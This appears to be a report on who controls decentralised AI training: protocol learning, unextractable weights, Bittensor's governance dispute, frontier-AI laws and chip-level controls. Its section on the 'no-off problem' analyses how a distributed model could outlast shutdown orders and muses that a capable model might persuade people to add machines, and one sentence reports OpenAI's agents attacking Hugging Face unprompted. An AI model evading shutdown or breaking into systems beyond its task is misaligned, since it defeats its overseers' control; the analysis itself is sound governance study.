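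An authority that only approves or stops large training runs seems more promising than one that also carries them out. It could provide most of the benefits people expect from a single authority, such as preventing reckless runs and stopping all developers at once, because these come from the power to start and stop training. It could also avoid most of the dangers, which come from one group holding all the best weights and deciding who may use them. However, it would give up some of the security advantages of a single site, and a government could abuse it by approving only its friends' projects. It would also have to find out about large runs before they finished, wherever they took place.

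## Should training be open to anyone who can contribute?

An authority that approves large training runs also decides who may not train. Supporters of open training don't want anyone to have that power. They would let people join a run without permission from a company or a government. They also think the world would be safer if many people controlled capable models than if only a few did.

### The case for plural AI

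In *Plural AI*, an interview with the site Superalignment, Ramez Naam (2026) says the greatest danger from AI is that it will concentrate power. Naam, a computer scientist, clean-energy investor and science-fiction writer, wants AI's abilities to spread as widely as possible. In *two ai futures to choose from*, he contrasts this plural future with a "Singleton", one extremely powerful system built by trustworthy people who happened to finish first. Everyone would then depend on those people having designed it perfectly. In the plural future, billions of people would have powerful AI and could keep one another in check.

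Naam thinks AI is more like the printing press than like nuclear weapons. He quotes Pope Alexander VI, who warned in 1501 that printing could spread serious evils and said the Church therefore had to keep full control of the presses. Martin Luther soon used them to circulate his theses across Germany and broke the Church's monopoly. Naam was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and moved to the United States when he was three. His father learned how much the Egyptian government had lied only after he could read uncensored books in America.

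Naam's most practical argument is about computer security. If only a few approved organisations have the best models, most people who run a website or a hospital network can't use them to find weaknesses in their own systems. Keeping weights private doesn't stop attackers from using AI, because many of them trick commercial models into helping. Naam expects defenders to win in the long run, but he admits that attackers adapt faster and that break-ins will probably get worse first. He would also like developers to use their models to check one another's models.

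In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), Alexander Long of Pluralis imagines students everywhere asking an AI tutor whether oligopolies are bad. Today they might hear conflicting answers from teachers, books and friends. If a few base models powered all the tutors, the companies that owned those models would shape what a generation believed. Small countries would have even less influence over models built elsewhere, but in an open network they could contribute chips and get a share of the decisions.

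Long has a commercial interest in this, since his company builds such networks. He has described its goal as a publicly owned, "uncensored" competitor to the big providers. Bittensor, the blockchain network that hosted the Covenant-72B run, is promoted in similar terms. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* presents Bittensor's complaint that frontier models inherit the values and interests of a handful of corporations. People who already hold Bittensor's token, TAO, gain when others are convinced by this argument.

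Naam's argument doesn't require open training. He thinks competition between several closed developers is already much safer than having one, and that open-weight models reduce the risk further. Meta provided such models without letting outsiders help train them. But Long argues that this supply won't last, because companies can't keep giving away such expensive models. If he is right, supporters of plural AI need another way to pay for training.

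The two men also disagree about the market. Naam thinks people can switch between models with almost no difficulty, so no developer has a natural monopoly. Long has called it a winner-take-all market, in which users are slow to switch and the best model dominates. If Naam is right, ordinary competition may prevent any one developer from dominating, and a huge shared network is less necessary. If Long is right, a successful network could itself become the dominant supplier, and everyone except its many owners would depend on a system they didn't own.

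### How protocol learning would work

Long calls his alternative protocol learning. A protocol here is a set of rules that the computers in a network follow, and the plan has four steps:

1. People connect their computers, and the network gives each machine only some of the model's layers to train.
2. The network records how much work each contributor does and issues ownership shares in proportion.
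3. After training, the model stays spread across the machines. Nobody can use it without a credential, which the owners of shares can pass on to customers.
4. Customers pay, and the owners divide the money.

Someone who supplied 1% of the computation would own roughly 1% of the model's use. Contributors would therefore have a reason to join runs they expected to produce useful models, and to do the work cheaply.

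The plan fails if anyone can copy the finished model. Someone with a copy could run it in one data centre, more cheaply than the network could, and take the network's customers. The shares would then be worth little, and few people would lend their chips to the next run. Long therefore requires the model to be unextractable, meaning that nobody can get a working copy with less computation than training it from scratch would take.

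Even if the model is divided among many machines, a contributor could collect all of it by repeatedly saving one part, leaving, and rejoining under another name to receive a different part. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough formula for the chance of this succeeding. For an attacker with 1% of the machines in a network with five copies of each part, success becomes likely after about 20 changes of assignment.

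Their defence is to keep changing the parts so that old ones don't fit new ones. Suppose the first part of a tiny model multiplies its input by 6 and the second multiplies the result by 0.5. Together they multiply by 3. The network picks a random number, say 2, multiplies the first part by it and divides the second part by it. The parts become 12 and 0.25, which still multiply to 3. A second change, using 5, makes them 60 and 0.05. An attacker who saved the original 6 and later obtained the 0.05 would have a model that multiplies by 0.3 instead of 3.

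In a real model, V and U are tables of weights on either side of a boundary, and T is a random table that has an inverse:

(V × T) × (T⁻¹ × U) = V × U

The machines delete T after using it. An attacker could find the missing correction by trial and error in the tiny model, but in a large model the correction is a table of millions of numbers, too many to find that way.

Long and colleagues tested the method on models with up to about a billion parameters. After 10,000 changes, the models predicted text almost exactly as well as before, and making a change every 30 seconds slowed them by only 3% in use. An attacker who tried to train mismatched parts into a working model needed at least 60% as many tokens as training from scratch. That would discourage most people, but it doesn't meet Long's definition. An attacker who could save up to 40% of the cost of training a very expensive model might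 still find it worthwhile.

The protection also weakens as the network makes more copies of each part. If p is the attacker's share of the machines, R the number of copies, S the number of parts and T the number of changes, the chance of collecting a matching set is now approximately

(T − 2) × (3pR)ˢ

If a model is split into ten parts with five copies of each, an attacker who controls 1% of the machines has about a 0.6% chance of assembling it over a million changes. With 20 copies of each part, the same attacker would probably succeed within a few hundred changes. Ten contributors who held the ten parts at the same moment could also agree to assemble the model. Long and colleagues assume that no group of attackers controls more than a small fraction of the machines.

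### Protocol models and open weights

Every contributor to Covenant-72B held the whole model, and the developers published the weights, so it was not a protocol model in this sense. The two arrangements give contributors and users different rights, though people often call both "open".

| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Protocol model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can run it | The company | Anyone with enough hardware | The network, for people with credentials |
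| Who can change it | The company | Anyone, on their own copy | The network, under its own rules |
| Who earns from it | The company | Whoever runs a copy | The owners of shares |
| Who can examine all the weights | The company | Anyone | Nobody |
| How a user could lose access | The company refuses | Hardly at all, with a copy | Prices rise, rules change or the network fails |

Much of the case for dispersed control applies better to open weights than to protocol models. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it no matter what its developer decides. A customer of a protocol model has no copy, and depends on the network much as an OpenAI customer depends on OpenAI.

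A model trained this way is also harder to inspect. People can know everything about how a model was trained and still not know what it learned. Long therefore claims too much in arguing that a network would remove the danger of hidden harmful behaviour by making all its data, algorithms and changes public. Researchers who wanted to look inside the model, as Anthropic's did with Claude, would need help from the network's participants to see the whole model at work.

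Protocol models do have an advantage against misuse. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, but people who wanted to change a protocol model would have to go through the network, where other owners could refuse. How much this helps depends on what the owners want. Owners who earn money from every customer have a reason to serve more of them, and Pluralis has used the word "uncensored" in describing its aim.

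### Dangerous abilities and unclear responsibility

The usual objection to plural AI is that it would give everyone dangerous abilities along with useful ones. Naam replies that every technology has done damage, and that the controls people propose could lead to totalitarianism. This reply is somewhat convincing for computer security, where a defender can use the same model as the attacker to find a flaw and then repair it. It is less convincing where defences take longer to build. If a model helped someone make a dangerous virus, other people's access to the model would not protect them until they had developed, made and distributed a vaccine.

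Another objection is that nobody would be answerable for harm. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, everyone knew which company had to explain itself. In a network, one group writes the software, others supply chips, and others score the work or own shares. Each could truthfully say it contributed only a small part. Long expects the owners to govern the model together and agree on safety standards, but his proposal gives no voting rules. He also accepts that people with more computing power would have more influence, so a few large contributors could make most decisions while sharing the blame with thousands of others.

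### The no-off problem

Long himself raises the most serious objection, which he calls the "no-off problem" and considers the core risk that protocol learning would add. A company can shut down its model by cutting the power to its data centre, but a protocol model keeps running as long as the machines still online together hold every part of it.

Suppose the model has ten parts and 100 machines hold each one. A government asks the owners to switch off, and each owner independently has a 95% chance of obeying. The chance that all 100 holders of a given part obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The chance that at least one machine remains for every part is therefore

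(1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰)¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

The model would probably survive the loss of 95% of its machines, though it would run slowly. If each owner had a 99% chance of obeying an order to switch off, the model's chance of survival would fall to about 1%. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that a switch-off has to be almost complete to work.

Owners would have a financial reason to stay, since leaving would mean giving up their income, and those who stayed could attract newcomers by offering them a share. Long also considers whether a capable enough model could persuade people to add machines, even without being self-aware.

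Long describes how outsiders could sabotage a dangerous training run in an emergency, depending on how the network checks contributors' work. The network might require a deposit from each contributor, repeat some of their calculations at random and destroy the deposit of anyone who cheated. Outsiders could then join repeatedly, send harmful updates and accept the losses. This sabotage would fail if the network could check every calculation with little extra computation. Long thinks people might then have to physically disrupt the communication lines. A network thus becomes harder to stop in an emergency as it gets better at rejecting bad work. Harmful updates also cannot affect a model that has finished training.

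An open-weight model is even harder to switch off than a protocol model, because anyone with a copy and enough hardware can start it again. A protocol model would be gone once every machine holding one of its parts had left for good, unless someone had saved a matching set of those parts.

Long still concludes that protocol learning would reduce the overall risk from frontier AI. He argues that it would bring transparency and shared governance, and would also ease the race between companies. Developers cut corners because they fear their rivals, but if a network could gather far more computing power than any company, they would gain more by joining it than by competing. This is speculative for now, because decentralised runs are still far smaller than frontier runs, and a network that small only adds another competitor.

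His other replies are reasonable about the abuse of concentrated power, but they don't explain how anyone would stop a dangerous model whose owners wanted to keep it running. Naam says he would reconsider plural AI if he believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk", which is the case where the no-off problem matters most. OpenAI's agents attacked another company without being instructed to, which a printing press can't do, but this is far from showing that a model could cause extinction. People who disagree about open training often do so because they disagree about how likely extinction is.

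### Who was in charge of Covenant-72B?

Supporters and critics of open training both assume that if many people own the computers, many people control the training. Covenant-72B is a good test of this assumption because anyone with suitable hardware could join its training without approval.

The developers, from the company Covenant AI and the research institute Mila, chose the architecture and the data. *Covenant-72B* reports that they took nearly all the text from one existing collection of web pages. For the last 14.2 billion tokens they used their own mixture, including about 27% instructions, 15% code and 13% mathematics. They prepared the text in advance and required each contributor to train on an assigned share.

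They also adjusted the run during training. When fewer people took part than expected, they postponed the planned reduction in step size by 13,500 steps. When progress stalled near the end, they cut the size of each shared update by 35%. They trained the model for conversation afterwards, without the network.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) explain the scoring system in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. They first used it to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Contributors could modify the software on their own machines, but they had to keep their copy of the model in step with the validator's, or their scores and payments would fall. In that run, the validator with the most tokens at stake decided whose updates counted. Lidin and colleagues call this a simplification that later versions could decentralise. It isn't clear whether Covenant-72B still worked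 this way.

The payment rule in the earlier run also favoured large contributors. It paid people in proportion to the square of how far their score was above the lowest one. If two people were 4 and 2 points above the lowest, their payments were in the ratio 16 to 4, so the first got 80% of their combined payment, compared with 67% without squaring. Lidin and colleagues wanted someone with ten chips to make one excellent contribution instead of registering as ten weak contributors. The rule improves the training, but it gives people with little hardware less reason to join.

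The rewards came from Bittensor, which divides its new tokens among many projects, called subnets. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, studied all 64 subnets active up to February 2025. Under the rules at the time, 41% of a subnet's tokens went to the people doing the work, 41% to the validators who scored it and 18% to the subnet's owner. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake, the tokens that give validators their influence. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake.

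Lui and Sun also found that workers' wealth predicted their income better than the quality of their work did. Earnings typically had a correlation of between 0.5 and 0.8 with stake, but only between 0.1 and 0.3 with validators' ratings. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI. Bittensor changed its reward system just after their data end, so the figures may not describe the network that trained Covenant-72B a year later.

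Several organisations could probably have ended the run. The developers could have stopped supplying text or switched off their validator. Cloudflare, which stored all the updates, could have refused to host them. The people who hold Bittensor's keys could have paused the blockchain, which coordinated the scoring and payments. The contributors had full copies of the model, so they might have continued under new organisers, but nobody had arranged for that. Pluralis could also have stopped its 8-billion-parameter run by turning off its own machines, because only they held the model's first and last parts.

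The best-known open runs didn't have a no-off problem during training, because control over them was still fairly centralised. Covenant-72B has had one since its developers published its weights under a licence that lets anyone use them.

### The dispute over Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, about a month after the model's release, Covenant AI left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports accusations by Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, against Jacob Steeves, a Bittensor co-founder who had helped Covenant's researchers develop their scoring system. Dare wrote that Steeves in effect controlled the network while saying publicly that he no longer ran it. He accused Steeves of cutting off the token payments to Covenant's subnets, removing its moderation rights, shutting down its infrastructure and selling tokens to pressure the company.

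Steeves answered the next day. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said he had no power to suspend payments. He had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's three subnets because, he said, they weren't running. The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that Steeves called honest criticism. He didn't respond to the claim that he controlled the people who could change the network.

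The German news site BTC-ECHO said at the time that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations. But Steeves's own defence shows how a large investor can hurt a project without any special powers. Bittensor sends more new tokens to subnets that attract more investment, so when he sold, Covenant's subnets stood to receive less. Contributors had no part in the quarrel but could lose money from it. Bittensor pays them in their subnet's own token, which is priced in TAO, and TAO fell 15% within two hours of Covenant's announcement.

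Bittensor's own documents support part of Dare's criticism. *Governance* explains that three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation control all major changes, and that token holders have no vote. According to Blockworks, any two of the three can pause or alter the blockchain, and the foundation hasn't named the employees who hold them. Steeves led the foundation until February 2026 and now works for the Rao Foundation, which runs the computers that add new records to the blockchain. A few people at these two closely connected foundations could stop or change a network that thousands use, though none of this proves that Steeves directs the key-holders.

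Covenant AI was able to leave with its model because the weights were public. Contributors to a protocol model who fell out with the people running the network could sell their shares or stop working, but they couldn't take the model elsewhere. Unextractable weights protect contributors' income against outsiders, but they also make contributors more dependent on whoever governs the network.

Bittensor plans to share some of this power. Under its *Governance Plan* (2026), a group of at most 20 chosen members would propose changes, and two of the three key-holders would have to approve each one. Up to 32 other people, drawn from the owners of the most valuable subnets and the largest token holders, would then have a day or two to vote, and the proposal would pass unless 51% of them voted against it. This would be a real check on the key-holders, but the people who supply the chips would have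 no seats of their own. The system was not yet in use in the summer of 2026.

Blockworks reports that Steeves is aiming for full decentralisation by around December 2027. If Bittensor achieves it, two foundation employees will no longer be able to pause the network over a quarrel, but they will also be unable to stop a dangerous training run unless the members have agreed beforehand who can order a stop and how the machines will carry it out.

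## Could governments oversee a training run that has no central site?

The European Union and three American states put legal duties on the developers of the largest models, which they identify by the amount of computation used in training. These laws suit training runs that have one owner. If thousands of people trained a large model together, officials could probably find the run, but the most important duties might not fall on anyone.

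### Why regulators count computation

Data, algorithms and finished models are hard to control because people can easily copy them and send them across borders. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of technical ways to oversee AI, Ansari (2026) explains that computation is easier to govern because large runs are visible, governments can keep people from getting the chips, and anyone with the right records can count the operations.

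Large runs are visible mainly because of the electricity they use. BLOOM, an open language model that took slightly more computation than Covenant-72B, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training. A frontier run on 100,000 chips draws about a thousand times as much. Infrared images can also reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. But climate simulations and other scientific work use a lot of power too, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often regulators would mistake them for AI training.

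Governments can restrict access to the chips because few companies make them. In 2023, TSMC of Taiwan dominated production of the most advanced chips, and its only competitors were Samsung and Intel. Counting is less reliable than it sounds. According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures, and none can check them independently.

### One owner with many sites, or many owners

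The trillion-parameter run planned on Covenant's network might need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 35,000 chips could finish a run of that size in 100 days. At 1.5 kilowatts each, the chips would draw about 52 megawatts, which is hard to hide on a single site. If 2,000 contributors shared them equally, each would have 17 or 18 chips drawing 26 kilowatts, about as much as 20 American homes. A real network would need more chips because of its slower links, but each contributor would still be hard to detect from outside.

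If one company owned all 2,000 sites, a regulator would have more sites to find but could still question that company and order it to stop. Kryś and colleagues consider decentralised training harder to regulate, and warn that a true peer-to-peer network might have "no obvious point of accountability or intervention".

Kryś and colleagues think such a network could be harder to control than an ordinary open-weight model. Serving an open-weight model to many users still takes specialised chips, usually in large data centres where a government can intervene. A peer-to-peer network could also serve the model on chips from many owners, which would add to the no-off problem Long described.

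They also warn that low-communication training makes it easier to arrange a run to avoid a compute threshold, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try. Detecting this would probably require cloud providers to share information with one another.

However, a network that recruits strangers can't be very secret. Officials could read about Covenant-72B online and could have joined it with suitable hardware. A hidden run is more plausible when one organisation controls all the machines and can keep its staff quiet. It is harder to establish who is responsible for an open network's run and who could stop it.

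### The laws and their thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its provider must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Broadly, a provider is a person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the European market under its own name, even if the model is free.

The three American laws set a threshold ten times as high, at 10²⁶ operations, and count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. California's law has applied since January 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. New York's governor signed an amended law in March 2026 that closely follows California's, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Wright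 Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the starting date for both the New York and Illinois laws.

*California SB 53* (2025) requires anyone who develops a model above the threshold to publish a short report when they release it, covering matters such as its intended uses and how to contact them (the text is from AGORA, a database of AI laws unrelated to Pluralis's system). Developers must not mislead people about catastrophic risks, and they must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes injury, within 15 days of discovering them. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

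Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year have much heavier duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights and respond to incidents. They must also give the state regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally. In Illinois, they will need a yearly independent audit from 2028. Only these developers face civil penalties for breaking the main duties. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeated violations in the other two states.

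No decentralised run has come close to any of these thresholds. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth as much compute as the EU threshold and less than a two-hundredth as much as the American one. Even if the compute used in decentralised runs kept growing 20-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured up to 2025, it would take nearly two years from Covenant-72B's release to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

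### A model with no company behind it

Suppose a dozen volunteers in several countries start the hypothetical run. They choose the data, write the software, and publish the weights for free, while 2,000 strangers supply the chips. Nobody forms a company or earns revenue.

Under the state laws, a frontier developer is a person who trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one. In California and New York, the person must also have used, or intended to use, enough computation to pass the threshold. A contributor who supplied one part in 2,000 of the computation would not meet that test alone, but the volunteers probably would meet it, because they started the run and intended it to be that large.

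The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would help, because both define "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". This phrase describes the volunteers well, and a court might even apply it to the whole network. California's AI law doesn't define "person", so whether it covers them would be more open to dispute.

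Companies that handled the model after training would mostly avoid the volunteers' duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that firms that only use, host or license other people's models aren't frontier developers under New York law. A website could store the weights, and a rich company could sell access to the model, without taking on those duties.

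| Duty | Who has it | In the hypothetical case |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts at release (three states) | Any frontier developer | Probably the volunteers |
| Report critical safety incidents (three states) | Any frontier developer | Probably the volunteers, if they learn of any |
| Protect whistleblowing employees (California, Illinois) | Any frontier developer | Nobody in practice, since there are no employees |
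| Publish and follow a safety framework (three states) | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Nobody |
| Undergo a yearly audit (Illinois, from 2028) | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Nobody |
| Pay civil penalties for breaking the main duties (three states) | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Nobody |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks (EU) | The provider of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Perhaps the volunteers |

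The volunteers would therefore have to publish a page of basic facts and report any disaster they heard about, but the state laws set no civil penalty if they did neither. That might change if one contributor were a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The laws add a developer's revenue to that of its affiliates, meaning those that control it, that it controls or that share an owner with it. A company that only lent chips wouldn't be an affiliate, but a court that treated the whole network as one developer would have to decide whose revenue to count.

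The EU's AI Act has no revenue test, so its duties are more likely to apply. But it only covers models that someone supplies in the course of a commercial activity, which can include supplying them for free. Volunteers who gave a model away could argue that their work wasn't commercial. They might also live outside the EU, where it would be hard to make them comply.

The spending test in the original version of New York's RAISE Act might have suited a network better. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the law would have applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, whatever they earned. At $2 per chip-hour, the hypothetical run would cost $168 million. But each contributor would have spent only about $84,000, so a court would still have had to treat them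 as one developer for the law to apply.

### Duties for the people who coordinate a run

Lawmakers could fix part of this problem by putting duties on whoever chooses the data, runs the software that combines the updates, or publishes the weights. Penalties could depend on the size of the run instead of the developer's revenue. Covenant-72B is evidence that this approach could work, because regulators could have contacted the organisations behind it before the model was finished.

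Nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them, so coordinators would need to register a large run before it started. This requirement would fail if the coordinators stayed anonymous or if a network had none, which some developers are working towards.

### Checks on customers and chip owners

Cloud providers could check the identity of customers who rent many chips, as banks do when people open accounts. Ansari rates this as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Ansari based the ratings on a personal reading of public documents, without a formal survey of experts. A 2023 US executive order set a precedent by requiring American cloud providers to verify foreign customers, though the government revoked it in 2025.

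Customer checks work best against a single large customer. In the hypothetical run, contributors who rented their machines would look like 2,000 small customers, possibly spread across many providers. The definition in the 2023 order can also miss such a network, because it covered clusters with links faster than 100 Gbit/s. That threshold is about a thousand times the upload limit given for Covenant-72B.

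Providers could also use software to recognise AI training from a job's power use and network traffic. Ansari reports one set of tests in which such software was 95% accurate. Even so, most of its alarms may be false if training jobs are rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the software is right about 95% of each kind. It would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others, so fewer than one in six of its alarms would be correct. Researchers haven't systematically tested the software against customers who want to mislead it, and it becomes less accurate when a run uses several providers.

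A registry of advanced chips would also cover machines that people own. Manufacturers would give each chip an identity, and owners would report when they bought, moved or scrapped one. A regulator could check a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. If the answer came back within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the sender, because light travels only 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go both ways. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years.

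A registry records who has the chips, but not how they use them. To cover the hypothetical run, it would have to include people with fewer than 20 chips, which would mean far more paperwork than a registry of large data centres.

### Features built into the chips

Ansari describes several ways to build the metered chips that Aguirre proposes. The most detailed design spreads thousands of small security circuits across each chip. When the chip's allowance runs out, these circuits block functions it needs. Each circuit uses up to 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would use up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100.

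This is the only remedy here that could stop a run without a coordinator's help, because it acts on each chip wherever it is. But nobody has built a working version. Estimates are that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. Older chips would keep working without it. Countries are also unlikely to accept chips that another country, such as the United States, could switch off remotely.

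Limits on how fast chips can exchange data look less useful. One proposal would cap a chip's communication outside an approved group at 1 gigabyte a second (8 Gbit/s). That would greatly slow an ordinary training run, but it is more than 70 times the upload speed that Covenant's developers say their contributors needed. Ansari quotes other researchers who think progress in distributed training makes such limits increasingly questionable.

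### Checking a treaty

A rule in one country wouldn't bind contributors elsewhere, so an effective limit on decentralised runs would need international agreement. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, have drafted one. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs. Members would verify compliance by tracking AI chips and checking how they are used.

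Inspectors could use existing technology to check large data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. But inspections take a lot of labour, and 2,000 small sites would need much more of it than 20 large ones. Chips are also harder to find than nuclear material, since they give off no radiation.

For most other treaty checks, Ansari finds that the most useful tools are the least mature. These include meters on chips and methods for proving afterwards which computation produced a model. Ansari expects them to take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy. Meanwhile, more countries may learn to make advanced chips, and governments could lose their influence over a few manufacturers between about 2032 and 2036. Those dates are rough, but they leave little time to get the tools ready.

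A treaty can work even if chips can be tampered with. Ansari argues that cheating should cost companies and smaller groups more than complying, and that cheating by a government should leave evidence for inspectors. Even a laboratory that could alter one chip under a microscope would find it hard to alter thousands.

### Would this mean controlling all computing?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, thinks the whole approach rests on a mistake. In *It's Just Distributed Computing*, he describes AI as a general function of the world's connected computers rather than a separate technology that governments could isolate. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) argues that governing AI would mean controlling data, chips, cloud services, software and the internet together. He warns that this would restrict free expression and competition and could concentrate extraordinary power.

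Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature. The remedies for decentralised training lend it some support, since a registry that covered every owner of 17 chips would be a big step towards the kind of control Mueller fears.

The reply is that governments need to watch only the runs near the frontier, not all computing. Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication training changes where the chips can be, but doesn't reduce how many a run needs. Ordinary computers can't easily replace the specialised chips. The hypothetical run's 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP is about 3,900 times what Pluralis used to train its 8-billion-parameter model, to which outsiders contributed 330 machines. At the same rate, the larger run would need about 1.3 million such machines for six weeks, plus 3,900 times the hardware that Pluralis itself supplied. A government could leave home computers unmonitored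 and still cover nearly everyone able to attempt a run of that size.

This answers Mueller's objection for the largest pretraining runs, but only while dangerous abilities require runs that large. As with MAGIC's limit, regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold as methods improved, and so monitor more and more people. Post-training is already difficult to cover, because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in pretraining, and too many people do it for regulators to track. To control it, governments would need something close to the surveillance Mueller describes. Kryś and colleagues suggest doing more to make society resilient to capable models that spread anyway, and think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve in time.

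## What would shared control of a training run look like?

Several parties can hold different powers over the same training run, which is a middle ground between control by a single authority and a network that anyone can join. Public institutions can train a model and give it away, data owners can keep the right to withdraw their data, and a company can let outsiders examine work it still controls.

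### Models trained with public money

Switzerland's Apertus is the clearest example of public pretraining. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with CSCS, the national supercomputing centre. They released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The technical report, *Apertus* by Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), lists contributors from ten organisations, including a law firm.

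The team trained the models on Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, and used up to 4,096 of them at once. They trained the larger model on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, about 40% of them non-English. Its training compute works out to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 13 times that of Covenant-72B but below the EU's threshold.

The data rules were stricter than most companies'. Many website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell automated collectors to stay away. The Swiss team applied the objections that sites had made by early 2025 to older copies of those sites too. They also tried to stop the model from memorising text word for word. During training, the program leaves some tokens out of the loss, choosing them by a fixed calculation on the words just before. The same tokens are left out in every copy of a passage, so the model never learns to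 predict them from that passage and tends to depart from the original wording when reproducing it.

On six tests of general language ability, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus base model averaged 67.5%. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had released more than a year earlier, averaged 67.3%, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B averaged 69.8%. Llama is a useful comparison because it had the same number of parameters and about as many training tokens. Respecting the objections doesn't seem to have lowered Apertus's scores much on these tests, though better methods available by 2025 may have offset some of the loss. After post-training, Apertus was well behind the best open-weight models in mathematics and programming.

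Apertus is public in the sense that public institutions made the decisions about its training. The universities' researchers started the run and chose the data. They also wrote a charter for how the model should answer controversial questions, based on Swiss values such as neutrality and consensus, and asked a small sample of residents whether they agreed with it. Outsiders had little part in the researchers' choices, but they can check them because anyone may download the weights and rebuild the training data.

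BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from 2022, involved more people in those choices. More than 1,000 researchers joined BigScience, a workshop that the company Hugging Face coordinated, and divided into groups to work on data, design and testing. They trained the model in 46 human languages on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. For Covenant-72B, many owners supplied machines, but a few developers made the decisions. BLOOM is the better precedent for sharing decisions, even though it was trained on a single computer.

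The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, publishes its OLMo models with their data, code and intermediate versions. *OLMo* (2024) argues that this lets others build on a model instead of repeating the training. It accepts that people might misuse the model, but argues that a stricter licence would have done little for safety because comparable models were already available under loose licences. That argument was reasonable for a model with 7 billion parameters, but it would be much weaker for a model more capable than any other open one.

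All these models are far from the frontier. Training Grok 4 took about 80 times as much computation as training Apertus, and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on roughly ten times as many chips as Alps contains. On general tests, Apertus matched a Meta model from July 2024 that wasn't the company's largest at the time. Public laboratories have shown that they can run a large training project competently, but it remains unclear whether any government will pay for one at the frontier.

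### Parts that their owners can take back

Newspapers, hospitals and other owners of useful text often won't hand it over, even to a public project. *FlexOlmo* (2025), also from Ai2, describes a way for them to contribute without doing so:

1. An organiser trains a model on public data and gives every data owner a copy.
2. Each owner adds a new part, called an expert, and trains it on private data. The public part stays fixed.
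3. The owners send back their experts but keep the data.
4. The organiser combines the experts in one model. For each token, a component called a router scores the experts and mixes the outputs of those that score highest.

The owners don't need to work at the same time or exchange updates. Their experts fit together because each one was trained to work with the same fixed public part.

The router turns scores into shares with the softmax formula. If expert i has the score sᵢ, its share is

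exp(sᵢ) ÷ (the sum of exp(s) over the selected experts)

Suppose that for some word the public expert scores 2, a newspaper's expert 1 and a mathematics expert 0. Their shares are about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the newspaper withdraws, the organiser deletes its expert, and the other two shares rise to 88% and 12%. Nobody has to retrain the model, whereas removing one newspaper's influence from an ordinary model would mean retraining it or using methods that may not remove all of that influence.

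Ai2's researchers tested models with up to 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion were active on any token. Adding the experts improved average results across 31 tests by 41% over the public model alone. Much of that gain is unsurprising, since the combined model was larger and had seen more data. The combined model also beat a conventional model of the same general type trained on all the data together with the same amount of computation, which is more impressive. However, the researchers acted as the data owners themselves, using collections that resembled private ones, so the tests didn't involve real institutions with conflicting interests.

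FlexOlmo shares only one of the five powers, the choice of data. The organiser keeps the rest, including decisions about whether to start and whose experts to accept. A data owner who withdraws can have their expert removed from a service that the organiser runs, but not from copies that other people have downloaded. People may also be able to extract some of the text an expert was trained on, so a hospital would need further protection before sharing its expert.

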